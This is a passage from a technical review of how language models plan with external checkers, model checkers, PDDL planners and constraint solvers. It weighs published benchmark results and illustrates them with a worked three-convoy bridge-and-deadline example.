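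These experiments provide little evidence about missing rules, because the checkers were the benchmarks' own scoring code. In Meeting Planning the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the only rule checker that Gundawar and colleagues describe for it looks for clashes of time and place. A plan to meet just one friend would pass. The calendar benchmark's scoring code allowed only one right answer to each problem, so it would have rejected good schedules if used unchanged as a checker. Gundawar and colleagues rewrote it after finding problems with several right answers. The code behind two published benchmarks needed this much care, so a headquarters should expect its first set of movement rules to need some too.

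The language models in the table date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them (2025)* claims that better prompting alone can beat earlier results that relied on external checkers. That would weaken the case for using the loop to raise scores, but a checker would still be useful, because even when a language model gets 19 plans in 20 right, its output doesn't show which one is wrong.

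### Checking each step as the model proposes it

A checker can also test each action as the model proposes it, before the plan is finished. In *SymPlanner*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a program carry out each proposed action in a symbolic copy of the block-stacking world and immediately return invalid actions for correction. A second language-model component compared the remaining candidates and kept the best. They tested the system on 20 problems for each of six plan lengths from PlanBench, a public set of planning problems for language models.

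With GPT-4.1, SymPlanner solved 54.2 per cent of the problems, against 25.0 per cent for the same language model with four worked examples in its prompt. On the longest plans, of twelve steps, the scores were 60 and 10 per cent. SymPlanner made 32 attempts at each problem, which could explain part of its advantage, but a rival method that also made 32 attempts, without a symbolic world, solved only 10.8 per cent. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the correction of invalid actions, SymPlanner's score fell to 20.8 per cent. The scores for single lengths are rough because there were only 20 problems at each length, but the gap in the totals is hard to attribute to chance.

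Step-by-step checking can approve a series of legal steps that makes the deadline impossible to meet. In the convoy problem, suppose the language model sends A across, then B, and only then adds a step for C. Sending A and B first is legal, but the detour takes 120 minutes, so C had to leave by minute 30 to meet the deadline. By minute 80, no legal step can get C there on time. Checking the whole plan would reveal the late arrival, but a system that checks single steps needs a way to return to an earlier state and try again.

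### When a language model checks its own plan

All this assumes that the checker is separate software. Asking the language model whether its own plan is right would take much less work. People who favour this often argue that checking an answer is easier than finding one, which is true for ordinary algorithms on many problems.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested how well GPT-4 could check its own answers. They used three kinds of problem whose answers a program can check: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and block-stacking. GPT-4 wrote an answer, then judged it in a separate prompt. If it judged the answer wrong, it wrote a criticism and tried again with the whole history in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

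In almost all the domains, having GPT-4 check its own answers gave worse results than taking its first answer, and more rounds made them worse still. This was mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and replaced them. Scores rose substantially when a sound checker judged the answers instead (VAL for the block-stacking).

They then reduced the feedback from the sound checker. In many cases it hardly mattered whether GPT-4 was given detailed reasons or told only that its answer was wrong. Most or all of the gain remained even when GPT-4 was given just the original prompt again, with no history, until the checker accepted an answer. Much of the loop's benefit came from having a reliable test for when to stop. Gundawar and colleagues found that reasons mattered more in calendar scheduling, where a bare rejection did consistently worse than a full explanation, and the first reason alone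 did about as well as the full list. How much the reasons help seems to depend on the task and the language model. Because a sound checker accepts only valid plans, the reasons affect only how soon one turns up.

GPT-4 is an old model, and its failure as a judge doesn't carry over to newer ones. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had two later models sort PlanBench plans into valid and invalid. GPT-4o was right about 80 per cent of the time and made errors similar to GPT-4's, rejecting about a third of the valid plans. GPT-5 was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

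That is close to what a formal checker would achieve on these problems, and it is evidence against the general claim that language models can't verify plans. But the plans came from a benchmark, not from GPT-5 itself, so the result doesn't settle whether language models can check their own work. A model that misreads a rule while drafting may misread it the same way while checking. PlanBench problems are also short and cleanly worded compared with a division's movement order. A sound checker's guarantee holds for any plan, so long as the formal model is right, while a measured accuracy, however high, holds only for plans like those in the test.

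### Rules about order and time

Many military rules concern the sequence of events: engineers clear the road before the first convoy leaves, or two units never occupy the same crossing. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for rules like these. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- G *p*: *p* holds at every step from now on.
- F *p*: *p* holds at some step, now or later.
- X *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
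- *p* U *q*: *p* holds until *q* becomes true, and *q* does become true.

If *a* and *b* mean that convoys A and B are on the bridge, G ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) means that they are never on it together. If *r* means that the road is clear, (¬*a*) U *r* means that A stays off the bridge until the road is clear. LTL counts steps, not minutes, so the formal model needs a clock to represent the 150-minute deadline.

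A program called a model checker tests such rules. It takes a description of the possible states and the moves between them, and looks for a run that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample, which shows where the rule was broken. Some versions search only runs up to a set length.

In the main experiment by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 or GPT-4o read a plan in English and wrote both the description and the rule. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the description satisfied the rule. The description represented facts as true-or-false variables and preconditions as conditions on each change, and it used a counter to take the actions in order. The rule was typically F(*goal*).

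A bad step can go unnoticed in a description like this. If an action whose preconditions fail simply changes nothing, the plan continues to the next action. A draft that ordered C over the bridge and then around by the detour could still reach the goal and satisfy F(*goal*), but VAL would reject it at the bridge. The formal model also needs a rule that every action's preconditions hold when the action is executed.

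When GPT-5 wrote the formal model, the verdicts were right 95.9 per cent of the time. That figure excludes the 6.9 per cent of cases in which NuSMV could not parse GPT-5's output. Counting those as failures lowers it to about 89 per cent (0.959 × 0.931). With GPT-4o, the verdicts were right 52.1 per cent of the time, and more than a third of cases could not be parsed. On this benchmark, then, the formal route was less accurate than asking GPT-5 directly for a verdict, and it took about three times as long. The errors came from the language model's output, since NuSMV only checks the formal model it is given. Ramani and colleagues add that some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

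In *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026), a language model also writes the rules, but a human expert must approve them before use. The system is meant for robots and other machines controlled by software. It turns rules about order into LTL and then into an automaton, a small diagram of states that a program follows as it reads the plan. A separate logic program, Z3, handles rules about single actions, such as not picking up a block that has another on top. If a draft fails, the language model receives the faulty steps and the rule they broke. When the model's word probabilities suggest that a task is too hard for it, SafePilot splits the goal into smaller ones and plans them in turn, going back to revise an earlier part if a later one keeps failing.

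In one example, a driver had to visit cities C and D before going to city G. GPT-4o's first route took five moves and missed D. After the checker rejected that route, GPT-4o produced an eleven-move route that obeyed the rule.

Xu and colleagues tested their system on 50 block-stacking and 50 navigation problems, with up to 20 rounds of drafting. The full system solved the most problems, ahead of a version that didn't split goals, and a single attempt did worst. Telling the model which rule its plan broke worked noticeably better than telling it only that the plan was "invalid", as in the calendar results. Success still fell as the number of blocks grew. Xu and colleagues claim only that any plan the loop produces will meet the requirements, and they acknowledge that it may not produce one.

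The requirements are the approved formulas, and an approved formula can still misstate the rule. For the rule about the three cities, SafePilot's formula amounts to (¬*g*) U (*c* ∧ *d*), where each letter means that the driver has reached that city. This is stricter than the English rule because the U operator requires *c* ∧ *d* to come true eventually, so even a trip that never visits G would have to reach both C and D. This made no difference in the example, where G was one of the destinations, but the formula could reject good routes if someone reused it for another journey.

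When a language model writes the rules, the checker can guarantee only that a plan satisfies the rules as the model wrote them. If the model misreads the bridge's load limit, the same mistake can enter both the plan and the rule, and a sound checker will find no conflict between them. In the experiment by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a new formal model for every plan and nobody reviewed it, so the verdict could be no more reliable than the translation. In SafePilot, an expert reviews each formula once, and the system can reuse it for every draft under the same rules, which makes the review practical. Xu and colleagues hope to reduce these reviews by making the language model better at writing formulas. That would save the experts' time but remove the only independent reading of the rules.

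## Translating the task so that a planner can compute the plan

The loops described so far use software to reject bad plans, but the language model still has to find a good one. In another design, the language model only translates the task into a formal model, and a planner computes the plan. The plan then satisfies the formal model, so the main danger is that the formal model misrepresents the task.

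### From English to a problem file to a plan

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, set out this pipeline for robots. It has four steps:

1. An expert writes the domain file by hand, once for each kind of task.
2. A language model reads a new task in English, along with one worked example (a simple task and its problem file), and writes the problem file.
3. A planner reads both files and searches for a plan.
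4. The language model puts the plan into English, or a program passes it to a robot.

The pipeline was tested with GPT-4 on seven kinds of problem from planning competitions, with 20 tasks of each kind. In five of them, including stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and changing tyres, it produced correct plans for 85 to 100 per cent of the tasks. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, also with a worked example, it never got above 50 per cent. The planner could also search for the lowest-cost plan. In one example, a home robot had to put a bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner found a route that passed the bin on the way to the pantry, at a cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan went to the pantry first and came back for the can, at a cost of 31.

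Without the worked example, the pipeline solved none of the 140 tasks. In one block-stacking task, GPT-4 made up a fact called "empty" instead of using "arm-empty", and left out the fact that one block was on the table. For the same task with the example in the prompt, it wrote a file that the planner could solve.

Most of the remaining failures also came from missing facts. In a problem about robots painting a floor, the files left tiles unconnected, so the planner found no plan and the pipeline scored zero. Such failures are visible because a missing fact usually removes something the plan needs. A missing limit is harder to notice because it removes an obstacle, so the planner still finds a plan, without any warning.

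### The convoy task in PDDL

The convoy problem shows the difference. Here is a domain file for it:

```
(define (domain convoys)
 (:requirements :typing :fluents :durative-actions
                :timed-initial-literals)
 (:types convoy)
 (:predicates (waiting ?c - convoy) (arrived ?c - convoy)
              (bridge-free) (before-deadline))
 (:functions (weight ?c - convoy) (bridge-limit) (road-minutes))

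 (:durative-action cross-bridge
  :parameters (?c - convoy)
  :duration (= ?duration 40)
  :condition (and (at start (waiting ?c))
                  (at start (bridge-free))
                  (at start (<= (weight ?c) (bridge-limit)))
                  (over all (before-deadline)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (waiting ?c)))
               (at start (not (bridge-free)))
               (at end (bridge-free))
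               (at end (arrived ?c))
               (at end (increase (road-minutes) 40))))

 (:durative-action take-detour
  :parameters (?c - convoy)
  :duration (= ?duration 120)
  :condition (and (at start (waiting ?c))
                  (over all (before-deadline)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (waiting ?c)))
               (at end (arrived ?c))
               (at end (increase (road-minutes) 120)))))
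```

The problem file supplies the convoys, the starting facts and the goal. The weights of A and B are invented.

```
(define (problem three-convoys)
 (:domain convoys)
 (:objects a b c - convoy)
 (:init (waiting a) (waiting b) (waiting c)
        (bridge-free) (before-deadline)
        (at 150 (not (before-deadline)))
        (= (weight a) 30) (= (weight b) 30) (= (weight c) 45)
        (= (bridge-limit) 40) (= (road-minutes) 0))
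 (:goal (and (arrived a) (arrived b) (arrived c)))
 (:metric minimize (road-minutes)))
```

A name that begins with a question mark stands for any object of the right type, so one description of a crossing covers all three convoys. PDDL puts the comparison sign first, so the third condition of `cross-bridge` means that the convoy's weight must not exceed the bridge's limit. Conditions marked `at start` must hold when the action begins, and those marked `over all` must hold while it lasts. The line with `at 150` makes `before-deadline` false at minute 150, which rules out any journey still under way after that. The last line of the problem file makes total minutes on the road the quantity to minimize, as a rough stand-in for fuel.

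Suppose whoever wrote the domain file forgot the line that compares the weight with the limit. The table shows the best plan with and without that line, ignoring the tiny gaps between crossings.

| | With the weight condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy A | bridge, minutes 0–40 | bridge, minutes 0–40 |
| Convoy B | bridge, minutes 40–80 | bridge, minutes 40–80 |
| Convoy C | detour, minutes 0–120 | bridge, minutes 80–120 |
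| Last arrival | minute 120 | minute 120 |
| Total minutes on the road | 200 | 120 |

In both cases the planner returns a list of timed actions and reports success. It scores the second plan as much better because C spends 80 fewer minutes on the road. VAL would also accept that plan if given the same two files. The problem file still lists C's weight as 45 tonnes and the bridge's limit as 40, but no rule compares them.

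### Problem files and domain files

The missing line belongs in the domain file, which LLM+P leaves to an expert. An error in a domain file can affect every mission that uses it, rather than only the one mission a problem file describes. Domain files are also harder to write, because an order normally gives the convoys, the weights and the deadline but not the rule that a vehicle must not be heavier than the bridge can bear.

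The language model can do even less than it does in LLM+P. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six language models from 2025 translate only the goal. They work at Filuta AI, which uses planners to test video games. Experts there write the domain file once, and software reads the starting facts directly from the game. A headquarters could similarly take positions and fuel states from its databases, as SOCAP's designers intended, and use the language model only to translate the commander's goal.

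The models gave the right answer for 92 to 96 per cent of 90 goals, which company employees had written in ordinary English. Half the goals could not be expressed with the given domain file, and for these the right answer was to refuse. Each model wrote a goal anyway for two to four of those 45. In the convoy task, "reach the depot unseen" would be inexpressible, since the domain file has no way to represent being seen. If a model dropped "unseen", it would produce a solvable file. An earlier prompt led to many more such errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

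For domain files the results are much weaker. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, call writing them from English an open problem. They gave three language models (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's chat model) English descriptions of the actions in eight domains, had them write the domain files, and compared each file with a correct one that the models never saw. The comparison runs in both directions. If *P* is a set of plans from the correct domain and *P′* a set from the generated one, the score for a problem is

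½ × (share of *P* that is valid in the generated domain + share of *P′* that is valid in the correct domain).

The first share falls when the generated rules are too strict, and the second falls when they are too loose. If the convoy domain lacks its weight condition, every correct plan is still valid in it, so the first share is 1. If a planner then produces four plans from this faulty domain and three of them send C over the bridge, the second share is ¼ and the score is ½ × (1 + ¼) = 0.625.

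GPT-5-mini's files averaged 54 per cent without feedback and between 64 and 72 per cent with it, depending on the kind of feedback Oswald and colleagues used. The model got a perfect score in 17 of 160 runs without feedback and in at most 35 with feedback. One method produced at least one perfect file for every domain, but identifying that file required comparing it with a correct domain file, and a headquarters that already had a correct file would not need the model to write another. Stronger models may well do better.

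One kind of feedback came from running known good plans through the generated domain and reporting where they failed. This test can't reveal a missing limit, because removing a limit never makes a good plan fail. A headquarters that tested a new domain file only on successful plans from past exercises would also fail to detect missing limits.

The other kind used landmarks, which here are sets of actions where every valid plan must include at least one action from each set. In the convoy task, C's detour is a landmark by itself. If plans from the generated domain never include the detour, the rules must contain an error. But someone has to know the landmarks, and Oswald and colleagues computed theirs from the correct domain.

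### Writing constraints for a solver

A planner works out which actions a plan needs, but for many timetables and load plans the staff already know the tasks and only have to choose the times, routes and vehicles. A constraint solver suits this kind of problem. Given a list of unknowns and conditions, it either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that none exist.

The unknowns are each convoy's route and departure time. The rule of one convoy at a time, written earlier as a choice between two inequalities, can be used unchanged. A planner becomes more useful if the staff don't know in advance which steps they need, for example whether engineers should first build a second bridge.

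*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the TravelPlanner itineraries. A language model first listed in English the steps for setting up the problem, such as creating a variable for each flight date. It then turned each step into code, which looked up the travel data and passed the constraints to Z3, the logic program that SafePilot also uses. The prompt contained three worked examples.

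The system solved 93.9 per cent of 1,000 requests with Claude 3 Opus and 90.2 per cent with GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview, writing itineraries directly, solved 10 per cent of a smaller set of 180. Hao and colleagues report a best LLM-Modulo result of 65 per cent on the benchmark, also with o1-preview. The choice of translator still mattered, since the system solved only 67.8 per cent with Mistral Large and the same solver.

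The results also give a rough count of false passes. With GPT-4, the system delivered 915 itineraries, of which 902 satisfied the benchmark's rules. Z3 had found all 915 consistent with the constraints it received, so the constraints or the data behind them must have been wrong for the other 13, about 1.4 per cent of the delivered plans. A staff could not identify those 13 from the solver's output.

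Solving can also be slow. Z3 averaged 38 seconds for nearly all the requests it solved in the smaller set, and 1.3 per cent of all requests ran past a limit of 30 minutes. Hao and colleagues expect other solvers to be faster where every condition is a simple sum or inequality, as in many load plans.

### Finding the constraints that conflict

When no plan exists, a solver such as Z3 can also name a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, which is called an unsatisfiable core. Take the convoy problem with the impossible deadline of 110 minutes, and suppose the formal model labels its constraints like this:

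- LOAD: no convoy heavier than 40 tonnes may use the bridge.
- SPACING: only one convoy may be on the bridge at a time, for 40 minutes each.
- DETOUR: the detour takes 120 minutes.
- DEADLINE: every convoy must arrive by minute 110.

LOAD forces C onto the detour, DETOUR means C arrives at minute 120 at the earliest, and DEADLINE requires it to arrive sooner. The solver can therefore report LOAD, DETOUR and DEADLINE as a core, leaving out SPACING because it isn't part of the conflict.

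A core identifies one conflict, and there may be others. If engineers strengthened the bridge to 50 tonnes, LOAD would no longer stop C. But three crossings one after another take 3 × 40 = 120 minutes, so the solver would then report SPACING, DETOUR and DEADLINE. The staff would have to rerun the solver after each change to find any remaining conflict. Moving the deadline to minute 120 would resolve both conflicts.

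This is more helpful than a checker's rejection, which only identifies what is wrong with one draft. It also partly addresses an old complaint about SIPE-2, which could not drop a less important constraint when no plan satisfied them all. The solver can't identify the least important constraint either, but it gives the commander a short list to choose from.

Hao and colleagues had a language model use these cores to suggest changes to impossible travel requests. When no flight connected two cities, for example, the model looked up flights and proposed another destination. Simulated users then agreed or refused, and some would not give up a particular requirement, such as the budget. On 39 impossible requests, the system reached a workable trip within ten rounds 78.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the types of user. The rate fell to 63.7 per cent without the cores, and to 25.2 per cent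 when the language model listed suggestions without a solver to test them.

Success here meant only that the final trip was feasible. Dropping a city from a holiday matters little, but the military equivalent may be dropping an objective, and the commander should decide whether the remaining plan still serves the mission.

### Planetarium's warning about solvable files

A planner can often solve a problem file that misstates the task, yet early researchers often treated a solvable file as a correct one. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested for correctness directly, using a benchmark of 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files. The tasks covered block-stacking, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and floor-painting. The language model received the description and the domain file, and wrote the problem file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 per cent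 were readable and 94.4 per cent were solvable, but only 24.8 per cent were correct.

Many files can state the same task, so Zuo and colleagues needed more than a text comparison with the reference to decide whether a file is correct. For example, adding `bridge-free` to the goal of the convoy problem doesn't change the task, because the bridge is always free once all three convoys have arrived. Their program turns each file into a network of objects and facts, adds the facts that the goal already implies, and tests whether the two networks match regardless of what the objects are called. They prove that this test gives the right answer, but parts of it need separate code for each domain, and they wrote that code for only three.

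GPT-4o misread the task less often than the 24.8 per cent figure suggests. Many of its files added object types that the domain didn't use, probably because the model had seen other versions of the same puzzles in which types are normal. Scores rose a lot when the test ignored types. Long descriptions were particularly difficult, as were those that summarised a situation ("all the blocks are in one tower"), and military orders are long and contain such summaries.

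### How far newer models have closed the gap

The fullest recent evidence on problem files comes from Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They assume that a correct domain file already exists. A language model writes the problem file, and the system then puts it through four checks:

1. A parser tests whether the file is readable PDDL.
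2. A second program tests whether it fits the domain file, for example whether every object has a declaration and every fact has the right number of objects.
3. A planner looks for a plan, and VAL checks the plan it finds.
4. A language model acting as critic compares the file with the English description and lists any mismatches.

The system accepts a file that passes all four checks. Otherwise it sends the file and its errors back to the language model, which is supposed to make the smallest repair that works. The loop allows at most three attempts and ends early if the model returns the same file twice. None of the checks uses a reference file, since a real user wouldn't have one. Rosa and colleagues used reference files only afterwards, to find errors the checks had missed.

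They used four sets of 60 problems. The first came from Planetarium, and the second covered the same three domains but came from another benchmark, AutoPlanBench. The third, also from AutoPlanBench, covered depots, logistics and satellites. The fourth, which is the closest to military logistics, involved durations or quantities in tasks about depots, drivers with trucks, and planetary rovers. They could use Planetarium's test of meaning only on the first two sets, but they could test for an exact match on all four. An exact match required the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to minimise, though the names of objects could differ.

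The table gives the percentages without a worked example in the prompt, then with one. They exclude the few problems that timed out.

| Test set | Model | Accepted | Same meaning | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 → 58.3 | 26.7 → 41.7 | 20.0 → 41.7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 100 → 98.3 | 93.2 → 98.3 | 81.4 → 91.4 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 76.7 → 96.7 |
| AutoPlanBench, same domains | GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2 → 75.0 | 84.2 → 71.4 | 84.2 → 71.4 |
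| | GPT-5.5 | 98.3 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 98.3 → 100 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 98.3 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Depots, logistics, satellites | GPT-4.1-mini | 41.7 → 48.3 | no test | 56.7 → 65.0 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 100 → 100 | no test | 66.7 → 98.3 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 93.2 → 100 | no test | 61.0 → 66.7 |
| Durations and quantities | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 → 73.3 | no test | 0 → 6.7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 98.3 → 96.7 | no test | 6.7 → 13.3 |
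| | Opus 4.7 | 93.3 → 100 | no test | 25.0 → 21.7 |

On the simple puzzles, the stronger models have nearly closed the gap that Zuo and colleagues found. Without an example, GPT-5.5 completed 59 Planetarium problems. The checks accepted all 59 files, but only 55 (93.2 per cent) had the same meaning as the reference. The other four are very probably false passes, unless the English allowed two readings. All 60 of Opus 4.7's files had the right meaning.

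The last three rows are harder to interpret. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the checks accepted 93 to 100 per cent of the files, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference exactly. A file can differ from the reference and still be correct, since an extra fact that makes no difference to the plan is enough to break the match. On the Planetarium problems without an example, 14 of Opus 4.7's 60 files failed the exact comparison even though all of them had the right meaning. There is no test of meaning for tasks with durations and quantities, so nobody knows how many of the mismatches are harmless.

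Rosa and colleagues describe files that left out starting quantities or the quantity to minimise. In one task, a rover was supposed to recharge as few times as possible, but GPT-4.1-mini's file omitted this requirement and the checks still accepted the file. If the last line of the convoy problem file were missing, the planner could send A on the detour as well as C. Both would arrive in time, so the plan would be valid, but it would take 280 minutes on the road when 200 would be enough.

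The test problems were also easier to translate than a military order. Software had generated the AutoPlanBench descriptions from the reference files using templates, so each fact in a file had its own phrase in the text. Even the problems with durations and quantities averaged about nine objects and 23 starting facts, whereas a medium-sized deployment list has about 7,000 entries.

### The language-model critic

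Of the four checks, only the critic compares the file with the English text, so only it could detect a file that looks faithful but describes the wrong task. To test the critic, Rosa and colleagues read 24 files from the GPT-4.1-mini runs themselves, and its verdict matched theirs on 13.

| | People judged it faithful | People judged it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

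The critic rejected nearly half of the faithful files and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones. In one case it wrongly objected that a crate could not be "clear" while resting on another crate. In that domain, "clear" means that nothing is on top of the crate. The sample is tiny, and Rosa and colleagues chose it to cover different kinds of problem, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate. They did not audit the critic in the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 runs. A stronger model may judge much better, as GPT-5 did when Ramani and colleagues had it sort valid plans from invalid ones.

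False rejections did harm in this loop, as they did when GPT-4 checked its own answers. On the depot, logistics and satellite problems, when GPT-4.1-mini was given no example, 66.7 per cent of its first attempts matched the reference, but only 56.7 per cent of its final files did. In the same runs, the checks rejected 11 of the 60 final files even though those 11 matched the reference exactly.

### Making the translation more faithful

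The easiest way to reduce translation errors is to include a worked example in the prompt, though this doesn't help anyone find the errors that remain. LLM+P worked only with such an example. For newer models, an example mostly helps with conventions, such as which facts a file should list in a given domain. One example raised GPT-5.5's exact matches from 66.7 to 98.3 per cent on the depot, logistics and satellite problems, and its matches in meaning on Planetarium from 93.2 to 98.3 per cent. But GPT-4.1-mini did worse with an example on one of the AutoPlanBench sets, and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on the problems with durations and quantities.

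Two independent translations of the same order might expose such an error. Two language models, or a model and a person, would each write a problem file, and software would compare the files. Planetarium's program could do this for its three domains. In other domains, a planner could produce plans from each file and VAL could test them against the other file, much as Oswald and colleagues do with domain files. If only one file gave C's weight as 35 tonnes, a plan from that file that sent C over the bridge would fail when tested against the other. A disagreement might also show that the order itself is ambiguous.

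How many errors a second translation would expose depends on whether the two translators make different mistakes. If each got 7 per cent of problems wrong, independently of the other, both would be wrong on about 0.5 per cent (0.07 × 0.07). Real errors are unlikely to be that independent. Zuo and colleagues found that several models from different companies added the same unwanted object types, so two of them could easily have agreed on a wrong file. Rosa and colleagues, and Oswald and colleagues, compared generated files with references rather than second translations, so their results don't measure how many errors a second translation would expose. A person translating the order separately would probably make fewer of the same mistakes as a model, but would also take up much of the time the model was meant to save.

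The third remedy is to read the formal model back to the people who know the task. *VeriPlan* (2025) points out that existing verification tools often expect users to understand complex formal languages, and few staff officers read PDDL. LLM+P translates only the plan back into English, so a reader sees the route that C will take but not the rules that allowed it. Rosa and colleagues list explaining the file to the user and correcting it in conversation as future work.

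A fixed program would be safer than a language model for translating the PDDL back into English, because a language model might add a missing rule that would normally be there. AutoPlanBench already has templates that turn PDDL facts into English sentences. For the faulty convoy domain, such a program would print something like "A convoy may start to cross if it is waiting, the bridge is free and the deadline has not passed." That sentence describes the faulty domain accurately, but an engineer in a hurry might well approve it because the missing limit is hard to notice.

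It would be easier to ask the engineer for a plan that should fail, because that doesn't require reading any PDDL. For example, the plan could send a 45-tonne convoy over a bridge rated for 40 tonnes. If VAL accepts it, the weight rule is missing or wrong. Plans like this can reveal rules that are too loose, which successful past plans can't. The staff can rerun them whenever someone changes the domain file.

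## How well recent models plan without an external planner

The designs described so far are based on the assumption that a language model needs outside help to find a valid plan. That assumption comes mainly from tests of language models from 2023 and 2024, and results from newer models contradict much of it.

### The 2024 claim and its grounds

When Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the LLM-Modulo loop, they argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. In their tests, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. Claude 3 Opus did best of six language models on 600 block-stacking problems, solving 59.3 per cent with no worked example in the prompt. It solved none when the names were disguised, as in Mystery Blocks World. The researchers concluded that the models were probably retrieving plans similar to ones in their training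 text rather than working out new ones.

They also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text, however hard the question, whereas real search takes longer on harder problems. To explain why other researchers had reported success, they divided planning into two parts. One is knowing about the actions, for example that heavy vehicles can't use a weak bridge. The other is fitting the actions together, for example seeing that convoy C must leave by minute 30 to arrive on time. They granted that language models have much of the knowledge, but argued that in the reported successes either the steps hardly interfered with one another or a person resolved the conflicts through repeated prompting.

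The claim about checking is already weaker, because GPT-5 sorted valid plans from invalid ones almost perfectly on one benchmark. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a large class of well-structured domains, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) can learn to check plans longer than those they trained on. Without such structure, the problem is intractable for them.

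### Frontier models and planners on the same tasks

The most direct test of the claim about planning is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). It used eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, with 45 new tasks generated in each to reduce the chance that a language model had seen them in training. Some tasks had 477 blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and 16 steps.

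Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Earlier studies of language models used LAMA for comparison, and Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 competition. The last column gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's results when random strings replaced all the names.

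| Tasks solved (of 45) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Planetary rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
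| Collecting spanners | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so improvement has been fast. The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for problems like these.

Gemini's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the sandwich and spanner tasks, where the same few actions repeat many times and Gemini solved 89 to Scorpion Maidu's 53. Scorpion Maidu led 181 to 156 on the other six domains, including 64 to 46 on the rover and delivery tasks, which are the closest to military logistics. Gemini also solved four more delivery tasks with scrambled names than with real ones, so differences of a few tasks may be chance.

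Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks when the names were scrambled, and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini's written reasoning often identified four of the puzzles from their structure alone, so exposure in training may have helped it there. On the four it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks, and recall cannot easily explain so small a drop. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were scrambled, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of text). This longer reasoning weakens the argument from fixed computation, because a language model that reasons at length before answering can use more computation on a harder problem.

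These tasks had no durations or quantities, and any valid plan counted, however wasteful. The convoy problem has a deadline, a weight limit and road minutes to minimise, none of which the test covered. Corrêa and colleagues add that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

The language models also started from finished PDDL files. Anyone who has those files can run a planner on a single processor core, often in seconds, while a large language model needs a cluster of specialised chips. The comparison therefore shows that language models can now search for a plan, but not that a headquarters with only an English order can plan without a formal model.

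Other recent work is less favourable to language models. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), language models that wrote plans directly were competitive on an air-travel domain but much weaker at stacking blocks. A system that translated the task for a planner did best on all three domains tested. In a 2026 workshop paper, *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues still describe the best language models as limited in their ability to make long plans. They recommend that a planner decide which language-model agents to call and in what order. But the study they cite to show that language models cannot plan is from 2023.

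### Tasks in plain English, including impossible ones

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models planning tasks in English. It checked whether each plan was valid against a PDDL version of the task, which the models never saw. The 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, covered block-stacking, a robot carrying balls, deliveries by truck and aircraft, sharing work among computer servers, and finding hospital beds for patients.

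The four language models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all far weaker than the best current models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in long reasoning to test prompting methods other researchers had designed for such models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best models can do, but the kinds of failure are informative.

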